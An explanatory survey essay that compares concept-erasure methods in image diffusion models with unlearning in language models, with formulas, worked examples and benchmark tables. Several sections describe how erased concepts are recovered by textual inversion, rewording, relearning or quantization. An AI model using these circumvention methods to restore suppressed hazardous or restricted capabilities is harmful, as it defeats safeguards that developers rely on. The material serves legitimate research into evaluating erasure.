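# What concept erasure in image models teaches about unlearning in language models

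## What does it mean to erase something from a generative model?

A generative model is a neural network that produces new text, images or other data resembling the examples in its training set. What it learns from those examples is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Since 2023, researchers have tried to remove particular things that models have learned. For image generators, this is called concept erasure, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen style, object, person or kind of content. For language models, it is usually called unlearning, and the aim is a model that behaves as if it had not learned the chosen material. The two literatures developed partly separately, with different targets and tests, though they share much of their vocabulary.

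### How the models work

Most of the image generators in this research are diffusion models, mainly versions of Stable Diffusion, which was released in August 2022. During training, a program adds random noise to an image in many small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and the network learns to predict the added noise. To make a new image, the model starts with pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each step until a picture is left.

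Early diffusion models added and removed noise directly on pixels, which was slow and took a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) moved this process into a compressed space. A separate network compresses each image into a much smaller array of numbers, the model adds and removes noise there, and a decoder expands the result to full size in a single pass. Stable Diffusion grew out of this design.

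A text encoder, which is a separate neural network, turns the words of the prompt into lists of numbers called embeddings. The first versions of Stable Diffusion used the text encoder from CLIP, a model OpenAI had trained to give matching captions and pictures similar embeddings. Cross-attention layers inside the denoising network then compute how relevant each word is to each region of the half-formed image, and pass information from the words to that region in proportion. This is how the word "church" affects the noise the network predicts in each part of the picture.

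In symbols, training minimises the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, c, t)‖², where z_t is the compressed image after t steps of noise, c the encoded prompt, ε the noise that actually went in and ε_θ the network's prediction of it. At generation time the model usually makes two predictions per step, one with the prompt and one without, and combines them:

ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, t) + α (ε_θ(z_t, c, t) − ε_θ(z_t, t))

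The term in the outer brackets is roughly the prompt's contribution to the image, and α sets its weight. Several erasure methods act on this term.

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model, nearly always a type of network called a transformer, takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The system picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. Enough text about France will make "Paris" very likely after "The capital of France is", but the weights don't store that sentence as an entry, the way a database would.

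A language model takes in text and produces text, whereas an image generator takes in text and produces an image. In the image generator, the text encoder processes a concept's name and the denoising network produces its appearance. An erasure method can therefore break the link between the name and the appearance while leaving the model able to produce that appearance.

### Why anyone wants to erase things

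*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) lists complaints about image generators, including sexually explicit pictures, imitation of artists' styles without permission, and fabricated likenesses of celebrities. Developers could in principle filter such material out before training, but filters miss things. LAION-400M, a dataset commonly used for text-to-image models, still contained numerous offensive images after standard filtering. If a problem surfaces after training, filtering the data means training again from scratch, which costs far more than editing the finished model. Stable Diffusion's original training run took about 150,000 GPU-hours and cost around $600,000, which is small by the standards of today's large language models.

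The pressure to erase things from language models came first from law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and machine-learning researchers often take it to cover models trained on that data, although lawyers still dispute this. Copyright was the next motive, and Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, point to the suits that authors and *The New York Times* have brought against OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. The third motive is safety, as some researchers want to remove hazardous knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm. They measure this knowledge by proxy, most often with WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber harm.

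A company that runs its model on its own servers can instead screen prompts and outputs and leave the model unchanged. It can't enforce this screening on a model with open weights, which are parameters published for anyone to download, run and retrain, because whoever downloads the model can run it without the screen. Early image methods that only steered the generation process had a similar weakness. According to Pham and colleagues, people with enough access to a model's parameters can evade that kind of steering, and later methods changed the weights instead.

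### Removal and suppression

Changing the weights can either remove the material, so that the weights no longer encode it, or suppress it, so that they still encode it but the model does not produce it in response to ordinary inputs.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains why people confuse removal with suppression. Removal aims to eliminate the effect of particular training examples on the model's parameters, while suppression aims to prevent certain outputs. Early unlearning research dealt with classifiers, which choose from a short, fixed list of answers (such as dog or cat), and removal was the only goal. With generative models, which can produce an enormous range of outputs, the goal expanded to include preventing some of them. Bogen and colleagues doubt that suppression has much to do with unlearning and consider it closer to alignment,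 which means training a model to behave as its developers wish.

Their running examples are Spiderman and a toxic molecule. A developer can find a specific copyrighted picture of Spiderman, or a specific scientific paper, in a training set and leave it out. Removing the general idea of Spiderman, or the knowledge of how to synthesize a toxic molecule, is a different problem, because models assemble these from patterns spread over many examples, most of them harmless. A high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, but deleting all of high-school chemistry to prevent this would remove far more than intended. What a user could do with an answer about toxic molecules also depends on what that user already knows, a complication with no close counterpart for Spiderman.

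An output filter that suppresses pictures of Spiderman has to recognise him, so somebody probably trained it on pictures of him. Developers may remove Spiderman from the image generator and still need another part of the product to recognise him.

A model that no longer draws Spiderman when asked may have lost the character, or only the connection between the name and the character, and its outputs can look the same either way. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, 2026) tested 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers, which are simpler than generators, by finding features inside the network that were specific to the erased class and amplifying them while the model was running. With most methods the classifier largely recovered the class, so the information had survived in the intermediate layers and unlearning had mainly changed the final decision. The result is a reason to distrust output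 tests in general, but it does not establish what happens in a diffusion model or a language model.

### Retraining as the ideal

If nobody can read a fact out of the weights, success has to be defined some other way. Researchers usually compare the edited model with a hypothetical one that was never trained on the data. They split the training data into a forget set, which defines what must go, and a retain set, which defines what must stay, then imagine training a model from scratch on the retain set alone. Unlearning succeeds to the extent that the edited model resembles this hypothetical model.

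Yoon and colleagues state the strict version. Call the training data D, the forget set F and the remainder R. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so the same data yield a spread of possible models. Unlearning is exact if the spread of models it yields is identical to the spread that training on R would yield. Hardly any method achieves this at scale, so most work settles for approximate versions. A common one borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what a system can reveal about any single record. It requires that, for every set S of possible models,

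Pr(unlearned model ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(retrained model ∈ S) + δ

and that the same hold with the two models swapped. With ε and δ near zero, nobody could reliably tell an unlearned model from a retrained one.

Under this standard, a perfectly unlearned model may still answer questions about the forget set, because the same facts appear in the retain set or because the model can work them out. A score of zero on such questions can even be a sign of failure, since a model that refuses everything on a topic clearly differs from one that never saw certain documents.

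Retraining doesn't guarantee anything about outputs either. Suppose a developer deletes every copyrighted image of Spiderman and trains again. Photographs of people in Halloween costumes may remain, and the new model can still generalise to something close to the character. Also deleting comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form might prevent this, but it would ruin the model for almost everything else. Bogen and colleagues give the real example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its data included no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse but did include personal photographs, some from Disney World, and the model produced a recognisable Mickey Mouse when prompted with the name. Users can also put the removed material in a prompt, and the model may then reason with it as if it had never been removed.

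Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that some of this trouble comes from using one procedure for two jobs. Suppose a dataset has many circles and few stars, and the forget set is two circles and one star. A model retrained without those three examples still recognises circles, because plenty remain, but perhaps not stars. They call this untraining, and reserve "unlearning" for the larger job of matching a model that never saw any circle or star. A privacy request calls for untraining, while erasing a painter's style or a body of dangerous knowledge calls for unlearning, where the ideal is harder to specify because nobody can list every training example that contributed. They concede that for very general abilities, such as detecting edges in an image, there may be no natural set of examples to leave out.

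In practice, the forget set is often a stand-in for the training data to be erased. Researchers seldom control a large language model's original training data, and the documents in their forget set may never have been part of it. For image models, in what *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation* (2026) calls class unlearning, the forget data typically consist only of labels, so a word such as "parachute" stands for everything to be erased.

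### What an evaluator can change

Retraining a large model just for comparison usually takes too much compute, so most evidence comes from probing the edited model itself. An evaluator can vary three things.

Changing the input is the least intrusive way to test erasure. The evaluator rewords a question, translates it, mixes it with others or disguises it, and checks whether the erased material comes back. Yoon and colleagues cite several studies of language models in which such simple variations were enough to recover it. For image models, Pham and colleagues searched for input embeddings that match no existing word but would make the model draw the erased concept again. This left the weights unchanged, but the search required a copy of the model, so input tests sometimes need more than a user's access.

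The evaluator can also act on the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes between input and output, as Jang's test does. This approach requires access to the model's internals, and it can expose information that questions fail to elicit, however they are worded.

Finally, the evaluator can change the weights. The main method is relearning, which means training the erased model further, often on a small amount of data. Routine compression of the weights to lower numerical precision has also brought back supposedly forgotten material. Pham and colleagues excluded retraining from their tests, calling it a trivial way to undo an erasure if the evaluator has enough example images. But a stranger could realistically retrain a model with open weights. Relearning results are also the hardest to interpret, because further training can teach a model something new as well as uncover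 what it retained. Only a comparison with a model never trained on the erased material can separate the two.

All three kinds of test apply to both image generators and language models, but researchers disagree about whether the underlying tasks match. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) write in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, a survey of the image methods, that concept erasure and machine unlearning "fundamentally differ". In their account, concept erasure suppresses an idea, on the assumption that the model keeps ideas at least partly separate, while unlearning cancels the influence of particular training samples, mainly for privacy. That contrast fits deletion requests well but hazardous knowledge badly, because there too the target is a subject area rather than a fixed list of documents. Yoon and colleagues classify the WMDP work as suppression of a capability and would prefer that nobody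 called it unlearning. Triantafillou and colleagues group artistic styles, explicit images and dangerous knowledge together as things to unlearn, but note that researchers usually judge image erasure by its outputs, without requiring the weights to match those of a retrained model.

On two of these three accounts, erasing a painter's style and erasing knowledge of dangerous biology have the same form: someone names a target, gives some examples or only a label, and wants the model to stop producing it. Whether the two problems are also alike in substance depends on how each kind of model represents its target and what it takes to bring that target back.

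## How do erasure methods work in image models and in language models?

An edited model still has to produce something when a user asks for the erased material, so every erasure method needs a target for what the model's output or activations should be in response. The methods differ mainly in how they choose this target. Most of them exist in both fields because researchers borrowed from each other. They built negative guidance into the weights of image models in 2023 and into those of language models a year later. Misdirection of activations, gradient ascent, task vectors and closed-form editing mostly spread from language models to image models.

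### Erased Stable Diffusion

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), one of the early methods that change an image generator's weights. ESD builds on classifier-free guidance, the formula from the previous section that exaggerates the difference between the noise predictions with and without the prompt. That difference gives the direction in which the image would look more like the prompt, so guidance doesn't need a separate classifier to evaluate the image during generation.

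ESD reverses this direction. Write P(x) for the probability that the original model generates an image x, and P(c|x) for the probability, implicit in the same model, that x shows the concept c. Gandikota and colleagues wanted an edited model that generates images with probability proportional to

P(x) / P(c|x)^η

An image that is clearly a Van Gogh has a high P(c|x), so the division makes it less likely relative to other images. The exponent η sets the strength of this effect, and η = 0 leaves the distribution unchanged.

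Nobody can compute these probabilities for a whole image, but a diffusion model doesn't need them. By Bayes' rule, P(c|x) is proportional to P(x|c) / P(x). Up to a negative scaling factor, the model's noise prediction is the gradient of the log-probability, which is the direction in which a small change would make the image more likely. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, and the target for the edited model's noise prediction becomes

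ε_target = ε(x_t, t) − η [ε(x_t, c, t) − ε(x_t, t)]

In words, this is the unconditional prediction minus η times the difference that the prompt makes.

Suppose that, for one of the thousands of numbers in a noise prediction, the original model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "Van Gogh", so the prompt adds 0.3. With η at 1, the training target is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1. After training, the prompt lowers this number by 0.3 instead of raising it by 0.3. Guidance at generation time then magnifies the change. With a guidance weight α of 7.5, the original model uses 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. If its unconditional prediction is still 0.2, the edited model uses 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.3) = −2.05.

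Training needs two copies of the model, one frozen and one that learns. The learning copy produces a partly denoised image from the concept's name. The frozen copy makes its two predictions for that image, and the program combines them into the target and adjusts the learning copy to match. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 such updates, one image at a time. They supplied only a short description of the concept and no pictures, because the frozen model already contained information about what the concept looks like.

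Gandikota and colleagues also had to choose which weights to train. Cross-attention layers connect the prompt to the image, so training only those layers (ESD-x) links the erasure to the concept's name. ESD-x removed Van Gogh's style when the prompt mentioned him and left other painters' styles almost unchanged. Training the other layers (ESD-u) also removed features of his style from pictures in other artists' styles. This broader effect is a drawback when erasing one painter's style, but they recommended ESD-u for nudity because the original model often generates nude figures for prompts that never mention it.

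They acknowledged that other researchers had already used the subtraction to steer language models and image generators away from unwanted output while the models were running. Their contribution was to use the subtracted prediction as training data, so that the change ended up in the weights. They claimed that a user could not get around the change even with access to the weights, but recovery tests by Pham and colleagues in the same year contradicted this.

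Negative guidance also works outside diffusion models. *Obliviate* (2026) applies it to autoregressive image generators, which produce an image token by token, much as a language model produces text. Raising η generally strengthened the erasure and lowered image quality, but the best setting depended on the model. On Liquid, values of 2 to 3 erased well and kept quality close to the original. On EMU3-GEN, larger values erased more but sharply reduced quality. On Janus-Pro, the useful range was higher, with diminishing returns.

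### Erasure of Language Memory

*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to text with a method called Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). Two of its four authors, Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, had worked on ESD, which the paper cites as inspiration.

A language model has no separate channel for the prompt, since the instructions and the text to be continued enter as one sequence of tokens. ELM gets its two conditions by putting different introductions in front of the same passage. One introduces the passage as the work of an expert in the topic to be erased, the other as the work of a novice. If the model finds a word much likelier after the expert introduction, the word is evidence of expertise. The edited model's target is

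P_erased(token) ∝ P(token) × [P(token | novice) / P(token | expert)]^η

where every probability also depends on the text so far, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose we want to erase the topic of seamanship, the text so far is "To make a loop that will not slip, tie a", and the model is choosing among three next words. The numbers are invented, and η is 1.

| Next word | Original | Novice | Expert | Original × novice ÷ expert | Rescaled |
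|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bowline | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| knot | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| ribbon | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.34 |

The specialist's word drops from first place to last, and the vague but sensible "knot" becomes the most likely. Setting η to 2 squares the ratios, and the rescaled values become roughly 0.01, 0.48 and 0.52. "Ribbon" is then the most likely word, although it makes the least sense in the sentence. Setting η too high can therefore promote words only because experts avoid them.

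ELM is closely related to ESD. Rewritten with Bayes' rule, ELM's target for a whole passage X is P(X) × [P(novice|X) / P(expert|X)]^η. Without the novice term, this is the ESD formula with "expert" as the concept. ESD only pushes the model away from a concept, while ELM also pushes it toward writing like a novice.

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues used 5,000 short passages on biology and 1,000 on cybersecurity as the forget set, and trained the model to move its next-token probabilities on those passages towards the target. A retain term keeps its probabilities on other text unchanged. Without this term, the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, fell from 58.5% to 23.6%, about what guessing would give. For smaller models, they added a fluency term, which trains the edited model on text generated with the modified probabilities so that it learns to continue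 text fluently after the erasure takes effect. All the changes are made through low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to existing layers. The researchers put the adapters in the early layers, where edits targeted the erased topic most precisely.

### Misdirecting activations

Another family of methods sets training targets for the model's activations rather than its output probabilities. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first of these, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT). Like ELM, CUT uses the contrast between novice and expert. It takes the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that casts it as a novice at some topic and on one that casts it as an expert. It then trains the model to move its activations on hazardous text along that difference while keeping its activations on ordinary text unchanged.

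The careful choice of direction turned out to matter little. In an update of 23 April 2024 to their code page, which Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, reproduces, the researchers wrote that they had simplified CUT into a method with similar performance. This was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which became a standard baseline in the field. RMU replaces the novice-expert difference with a random vector. Call the activations at one chosen layer h, and let u be a random vector of length 1 that stays fixed throughout training. RMU minimises

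‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + β ‖h(x_retain) − h_original(x_retain)‖²

The first term pushes the activations for every passage in the forget set towards the same meaningless point, at a distance set by c. The second term, weighted by β, keeps activations on the retain set close to those of a frozen copy of the original model.

For CUT, Li and colleagues measured the error at one layer and adjusted only that layer and the two before it, which let them edit a model with 34 billion parameters. Their retain set was general encyclopaedia text. They had also collected biology and computing texts to use as retain data, but the method worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set, because closely related text retaught the model the erased material. As a result, the edited model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

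*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) contrasts RMU with negative preference optimisation (NPO), another common unlearning method, which directly lowers the probability of the forget set's text. RMU doesn't specify which words the model should produce. It corrupts a signal halfway through the network, and the later layers compute the output from it. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) showed mathematically that this lowers the model's confidence in the tokens it generates, which results in wrong or nonsensical text. The paper also found that RMU worked less well at middle and later layers, and proposed a variant, Adaptive RMU, to deal with this. Adaptive RMU scales the random target to the size of the original model's activations for the same text, instead of using one fixed c (*Improving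 LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, 2025).

*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) brought RMU to image generators by applying it to Stable Diffusion's CLIP text encoder. Earlier work had traced visual attributes such as styles to the encoder's first block of layers, and a method called Diff-QuickFix already edited only that block. So Lee and colleagues first tried RMU there, pushing the block's activations for the target concept towards random vectors.

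The random push removed more nudity than Diff-QuickFix but left the model much worse at drawing ordinary captions. On 931 prompts known to elicit inappropriate images, the unedited model drew nudity 24.81% of the time, compared with 7.09% after Diff-QuickFix and 0.75% after the random push. The CLIP score on ordinary captions, which measures how well a picture matches its text, fell from 0.310 to 0.273 with Diff-QuickFix and to 0.187 with the random push. Lee and colleagues say this happens because the first block holds general-purpose pieces that many concepts share, and complete concepts form only in the last block.

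High-Level Representation Misdirection (HiRM) therefore compares the last block's output with a target but adjusts only the first block's weights to reduce the difference. In one version the target is a random vector, as in RMU. In the other it is the embedding of a broader idea, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh". Nudity has no obvious broader idea, so its target is the encoder's output for a prompt describing nudity, minus an estimate of the part that nudity contributed.

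| Method | Target style absent from requested images | Other styles still recognisable | Target object absent from requested images | Other objects still recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% |
| HiRM, random target | 95.5% | 89.3% | 93.2% | 98.2% |
| HiRM, broader-idea target | 96.2% | 92.7% | 96.2% | 97.8% |

These figures come from UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 60 painting styles and 20 kinds of object, which a classifier recognises. HiRM removes styles slightly less well than ESD but does far less damage to everything else, most obviously for objects. Aiming at a meaningful target also did slightly better than aiming at a random one on three of the four measures. In the language-model work, simplifying the target to a random vector had reduced performance very little, but the two comparisons used tests too different to support a firm conclusion.

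HiRM changes only the text encoder, so a developer can use the edited encoder in another generator that uses CLIP. Lee and colleagues put it into Flux, a newer model, and changed nothing else. On the standard prompts for inappropriate images, nudity fell only from 4.49% to 3.23%. The drop may have been small because Flux also encodes the prompt with a second encoder, T5, which HiRM does not change.

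### Weight editing, gradient ascent and task vectors

Three other methods passed from language models to image generators, or at least drew on work there.

The first edits weights in a single calculation, with no training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, adapted it to concept erasure under the name Unified Concept Editing (UCE). In a cross-attention layer, one matrix turns each word's embedding into a key, which determines where in the picture the word applies, and another turns it into a value, which determines what the word contributes there. UCE rewrites these matrices so that an artist's name gives the key and value of a bland word such as "art". For each matrix it looks for the new version W that minimises

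Σ_erase ‖W c_i − W_old c_i*‖² + Σ_keep ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

Here c_i is the embedding of a name to erase, c_i* the embedding of its replacement and c_j the embedding of something to keep. This least-squares problem has an exact solution that takes under a minute to compute.

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues presented UCE as a generalisation of two earlier editing methods. MEMIT rewrites facts in language models, and TIME changes an image generator's default assumptions, such as that roses are red. TIME had no way to specify which concepts to leave alone, so an edit that made doctors female might do the same to teachers. UCE's main addition was a list of concepts to preserve, which allowed many edits at once. Erasing 100 artists from Stable Diffusion raised FID, an image quality measure where lower is better, from 14.49 to 15.09. With 500 artists erased, FID was 72.40 and the images no longer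 matched their captions.

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that edits like UCE's fit any architecture whose cross-attention uses linear projections, but Flux and some other recent generators have no explicit cross-attention layers. Work on the older design continues. *Empty SPACE* (2026), for example, computes the edit iteratively to make the new matrices sparse, meaning that most of their entries are zero.

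Gradient ascent is the crudest method. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) reverses a language model's training objective on the passages to be forgotten, so each update makes them less likely. The method has no natural stopping point, and it also damages the model's other abilities.

Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, applied the reversed objective from that work to an image generator's text encoder. They trained the encoder on four pictures of the target to make the denoising network, which they left unchanged, worse at reconstructing them. They stopped after four or five passes over the pictures because more would have ruined the encoder. The procedure took seven or eight seconds, compared with an hour for ESD-x in their tests.

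Task vectors get around the missing stopping point by first training a model to do more of what it should unlearn. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), the researchers trained GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments until it produced more of them. They then subtracted the resulting change in the weights, called the task vector, from the original model. The share of toxic output dropped from 4.8% to 0.8%, while the model's ability to predict ordinary encyclopaedia text barely changed. Gradient ascent also cut toxic output, but it damaged that ability to a degree the researchers called unacceptable. A random vector of changes did almost nothing, so the benefit came from the particular direction of the task vector.

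Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, extended task vectors to Stable Diffusion. They trained the denoising network towards the concept, then subtracted the resulting change in its weights, multiplied by a strength α. They did this because ESD and similar methods train on the concept's name and, in their tests, blocked only a small region of inputs around that name. A task vector doesn't involve the name. In a toy model that drew handwritten digits, subtracting the vector for 0 made the digit harder to obtain with any prompt they tried than training on its name did.

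Subtracting a task vector is imprecise. A large α harms the rest of the model and a small one leaves the concept in place, so Pham and colleagues had to build a further procedure to choose α. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) suggests why this is hard. It proves, for a simplified transformer, that subtraction succeeds when the task to be forgotten is unrelated to the others or contradicts them. A painter's style has much in common with other painters' styles, so the proof gives little reason to expect subtraction to succeed there.

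### What the models produce instead

The two fields part company over what a user sees after the erasure.

In Fuchi and Takagi's tests, image models still drew a picture after erasure, but it was sometimes unrelated to the prompt or too close to the erased concept. After they erased "Eiffel Tower", their own method produced a different tower, UCE, with "Paris" as its specified substitute, produced a view of the city, and ESD produced something unrelated to the prompt. After they erased Monet's style, ESD produced a photorealistic picture when asked for "a painting", and UCE, with "impressionism" as the substitute, produced something that still looked suspiciously like Monet. *All but One* (2023) also reports that ESD tends to map erased concepts to unrelated ones and to disturb the layout and meaning of other images.

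The usual scores capture such differences poorly. Fuchi and Takagi concluded that the score for how well an image matches its prompt is unsuitable for judging erasure, because an image unrelated to the prompt also scores low. For "Eiffel Tower", the original model scored 0.256, their method 0.212 and ESD 0.111. Earlier studies would have taken the lowest score as the best erasure, but after looking at the images, Fuchi and Takagi found it hard to call ESD the best performer.

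Language models fail in a more obvious way. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues measured this with reverse perplexity. They gave the edited model WMDP questions, let it write up to 500 tokens, and measured how unlikely the text was according to a second language model. Lower scores are supposed to mean more fluent writing. Their comparison also included RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text. The table gives their results for three small models. After unlearning, the WMDP score should be as low as possible (guessing would score 25%), while the MMLU score should stay high.

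| Model | Version | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cyber (%) | MMLU (%) | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
| | RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 24.8 |
| | RepNoise | 29.7 | 37.7 | 53.3 | 25.0 |
| | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 71.2 | 45.3 | 62.1 | 9.1 |
| | RMU | 49.4 | 37.0 | 40.1 | 4.1 |
| | RepNoise | 54.7 | 43.6 | 54.2 | 4.9 |
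| | ELM | 33.3 | 26.6 | 57.2 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Original | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 | 3.6 |
| | RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 3.0 |
| | RepNoise | 59.9 | 44.1 | 60.1 | 3.5 |
| | ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 | 7.4 |

These figures compare the methods on small open models from 2023 and 2024. They don't show what knowledge current systems contain.

The Zephyr-7B results match the paper's argument. RMU and ELM erased about equally well, but RMU's text became roughly four times as surprising as the original model's, and ELM's less than twice as surprising. On the two Llama models, ELM's text was no more fluent than RMU's, and on the Instruct version it scored markedly worse. But RMU had erased much less there, and a method that barely changes how the model handles a topic is unlikely to make its text less fluent, so this comparison isn't very informative. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues concede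 that a more thorough search of RMU's settings might have changed its results in a separate test on Harry Potter, and the same may be true here.

Reverse perplexity is also an unreliable guide. In one experiment on Zephyr-7B, the researchers replaced two parts of ELM's training with random material, and the model answered a question about viruses by repeating a meaningless fragment with rising numbers attached. This output scored 9.5, better than the complete method's 11.0 (lower is better), presumably because repetition is easy to predict. The complete method answered the same question in recognisable English but did not really address it. The researchers admit that ELM's text is sometimes incoherent even when it is fluent.

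The researchers found a likely cause of RMU's trouble. On erased topics, both methods made the size of the activations abnormal in the early layers. Under ELM it returned to normal by the middle of the network, but under RMU it stayed abnormal to the end, so the layers that determine the next word received activations unlike those in training. Larger models seem to stay fluent more easily. Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3 70B did so under ELM without the extra fluency term, which the researchers attribute to larger models distinguishing expert text from novice text more precisely.

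The contrast with images probably comes from how each kind of model uses its prompt. A diffusion model can generate a plausible picture without a prompt, and ESD's target starts from that unconditional prediction. If an edit distorts the prompt's contribution, the denoising network still turns noise into a picture of something, and it can correct the whole image at each step. A language model has no such fallback, because RMU scrambles the activations it needs to form a sentence, and each bad token becomes part of the text it must continue.

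Image models can break under heavy edits, as they did when UCE erased 500 artists and in Lee and colleagues' first attempt. The damage in those cases appeared on ordinary prompts, whereas RMU produces broken text on the erased topic and leaves the model's other answers mostly sound.

Broken text is a failure if an unlearned model is supposed to behave like one that was never trained on the removed material. A model that had never seen any virology would answer a virology question with fluent guesses. If a model writes gibberish on one subject but writes well about everything else, a user can tell that someone has edited it and which subject they edited. Gibberish also makes a low WMDP score harder to interpret, because a model with disrupted activations will do badly on multiple-choice questions whether or not the knowledge is still in its weights.

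## Does an image model still hold a concept that has been erased from it?

An image generator asked for an erased concept usually still draws a competent picture of something else. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that a diffusion model does the same when given a string of random letters, so the picture alone can't show whether an edit removed the concept or suppressed it. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) suggests that the two cases should differ under small disturbances, which should not be enough to bring a concept back if the edit left no usable traces of it.

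Because further training can also teach a model something new, many researchers have kept the erased model's weights fixed and changed only the prompt, the half-finished image or the activations.

### Finding the concept under another word

In their 2023 paper, Pham and colleagues tested seven erasure methods for Stable Diffusion, all they could find up to September of that year. Five of them change the weights. Besides ESD and UCE, these are:

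- Selective Amnesia, which retrains the model to draw a substitute (clowns or middle-aged people in place of a celebrity) while protecting the weights that matter most for everything else
- Forget-Me-Not, which weakens the attention that the concept's words receive in the cross-attention layers
- Ablating Concepts, which retrains the model to treat the target like a broader or similar concept

The other two, Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion, steer each denoising step away from the unwanted concept without changing the weights.

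The test used textual inversion, which normally lets users add their own concept to a model's vocabulary. Textual inversion freezes the model's weights and adjusts the embedding of one invented word so that the model, when prompted with that word, predicts the noise added to a few example pictures as accurately as possible. Pham and colleagues assumed that the tester has a copy of the erased model, knows which method erased the concept, can find example pictures online and owns a fairly powerful computer.

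They erased six artistic styles, ten kinds of object, two celebrities and nudity. For each object and celebrity, a separate classifier checked 500 generated pictures. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the classifier recognised the erased concept, first when the prompt used the ordinary name and then when it used the learned word.

| Method | Objects, ordinary name | Objects, learned word | Celebrities, ordinary name | Celebrities, learned word |
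|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.9 | | 90.9 | |
| ESD | 0.2 | 60.1 | 0.4 | 60.7 |
| UCE | 2.9 | 59.4 | 0.0 | 62.3 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9 | 44.6 | 0.3 | 47.0 |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04 | 45.5 | 1.9 | 76.6 |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6 | 40.3 | 4.8 | 67.1 |
| Negative Prompt | 28.6 | 76.2 | 44.7 | 73.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 23.0 | 79.5 | 5.0 | 72.3 |

Across the seven methods, recognition of objects rose from 9.9% to 57.9%. Pham and colleagues report that recognition of celebrities rose from 8.2% to 67.1%, although the figures in their table average closer to 66%. For styles, 50 human raters saw five real works by an artist and scored from 1 to 5 how confident they were that another picture shared the style. The average score was 1.31 for pictures made with the artist's name and 3.7 for pictures made with the learned word. For nudity, a detector counted exposed body parts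 in pictures made from a standard set of prompts, and the average count rose from 26.2 to 170.9.

They describe all seven methods as fully circumvented, which slightly overstates their results. After erasure with Forget-Me-Not, the learned word produced no recognisable churches or springer spaniels, and chain saws in only 0.2% of pictures. They attribute such failures to the edited models drawing badly even for prompts unrelated to the erased concept.

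Pham and colleagues concluded that the methods acted as input filters. Every method worked when the prompt named the concept, but the model could still draw the concept when given an embedding that the edit had not covered. They also gave embeddings learned from erased models to the original Stable Diffusion, and it drew the concept too, so those embeddings evidently had much the same meaning in the model before and after the edit.

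Negative Prompt steers image generation away from a concept without changing the model's weights, so the concept is certainly still there. Ordinary textual inversion nevertheless failed to recover it, and Pham and colleagues succeeded only after adapting the search to account for the steering. Since the test can miss a concept that is still present, a failed recovery is weak evidence that an edit removed anything.

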